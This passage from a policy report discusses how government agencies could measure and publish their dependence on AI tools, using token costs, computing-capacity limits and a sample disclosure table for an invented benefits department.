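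Token counts alone are a poor guide to dependence. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so a 300-page report comes to roughly 200,000 tokens and a 30-page claim file to 20,000. If staff in the policy department summarise 4,000 such reports a week, they use 800 million tokens. The benefits department uses only 600 million on its 30,000 claims, but it depends on the tool far more. At an invented price of $5 per million tokens, it pays $3,000 a week, and without the tool it would leave 14,000 claims a week undecided.

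The number of tokens can also change when the work doesn't. An agent that takes ten steps may send the same file to the model ten times, and a newer model may write more before it answers. The research firm Gartner says suppliers are not open about how they calculate and bill tokens, so one company's count may not be comparable with another's. Some spending will be hard to find because agencies can buy ChatGPT through resellers and cloud marketplaces, and a purchase inside a larger cloud contract will rarely appear under its own name in public records.

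### Limited computing capacity

A shortage of computing power can also keep staff from using as much AI as they want. Stanley expects this shortage to be "difficult for us to overcome".

Agents make this harder. Suppose half a million people each make ten requests a day, for a total of 5 million. If 100,000 of them also run one agent a day that calls the model 50 times, the load doubles but the number of users stays the same.

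A department that is short of computing capacity can limit requests, slow them down or send them to a smaller model. Any of these can make use level off, and a forecaster looking only at user counts would conclude that demand had stopped growing. The number of requests that the platform refused or delayed would show whether demand or capacity caused the plateau. If it is close to zero, the cause is demand, but if it is large, use will jump when new machines arrive.

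The shortage probably also slows dependence, because a sensible manager won't cut 500 posts for a tool that may be unavailable on the busiest day of the year. But it raises the risk for services that already depend on AI. In a crisis every office wants more at once, and another supplier may have no room for a large new customer, which lengthens T in the formula.

### What an agency could publish

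The table below is a minimum report for each important service, filled in for the invented benefits department over four weeks.

| Item | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, and staff with access | 10,000 and 1,000 | payroll, account list |
| People by days of use, out of 20 | 1 to 4 days: 40; 5 to 11 days: 110; 12 or more: 850 | logs of all official tools, each person once |
| Working hours spent with AI | 4% | random sample of 500 staff, with the response rate |
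| Claims decided, and share with an AI draft | 120,000, all with a draft | case system |
| Drafts that caseworkers changed or discarded | 22% | case system |
| Agents in regular use, and agents built | 6 and 140 | platform logs |
| Output on a day without the tool | 53% of normal | 50 caseworkers chosen at random |
| Caseworkers hired since the tool arrived | 40% | payroll |
| Time to switch supplier | 8 weeks, last rehearsed in March | IT team |
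| Spending on AI, all suppliers | $12,000 | finance team |
| Outages, and requests refused or delayed | 3 hours and 1.2% | platform logs |

An outsider could calculate the backlog of 112,000 claims from three rows: claims decided, output on a day without the tool, and time to switch. A second report a year later would show whether dependence was growing, even if the number of users had not changed. For a service like the policy department's, the first three rows and the spending would be enough until it began to do some of its work through the tool.

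The main privacy worry is that managers will use the logs to watch individuals. This worry is reasonable, and it could also damage the data, since staff who expect to be ranked will either pad their use or move to private accounts. None of the rows has to include a name. An analyst can count people in bands of days, merge any band with fewer than ten people, and delete the link to individual accounts once the bands are complete. Results from the test day should never be used in anyone's appraisal, or caseworkers will have a reason to rush or slow down.

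Security officials might object that attackers could use the table to choose which service to hit. They would be right about defence and a few other services. The agencies that run them could give the full figures to auditors and legislators and publish only a range, such as "25% to 50% of output at risk", after a delay of some months.

Collecting these data would take a modest amount of staff time in a department of 10,000 people. Most rows come from logs, payroll and accounts that the department already keeps. A ten-minute survey of 500 people each quarter takes about 330 hours a year. A half-time analyst and a yearly rehearsal that takes ten people two weeks bring the total to a little over 2,100 hours, or about one full-time job. Fifty caseworkers working without AI for a day would decide about 140 fewer claims, out of 390,000 in the quarter. Changing the case system to record the AI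 step is a separate, one-off expense that could be large where the system is old. The rehearsal takes the most time each year after the analyst, but a department that decides 30,000 claims a week with one supplier's model needs to rehearse losing that model whether or not it publishes the result.
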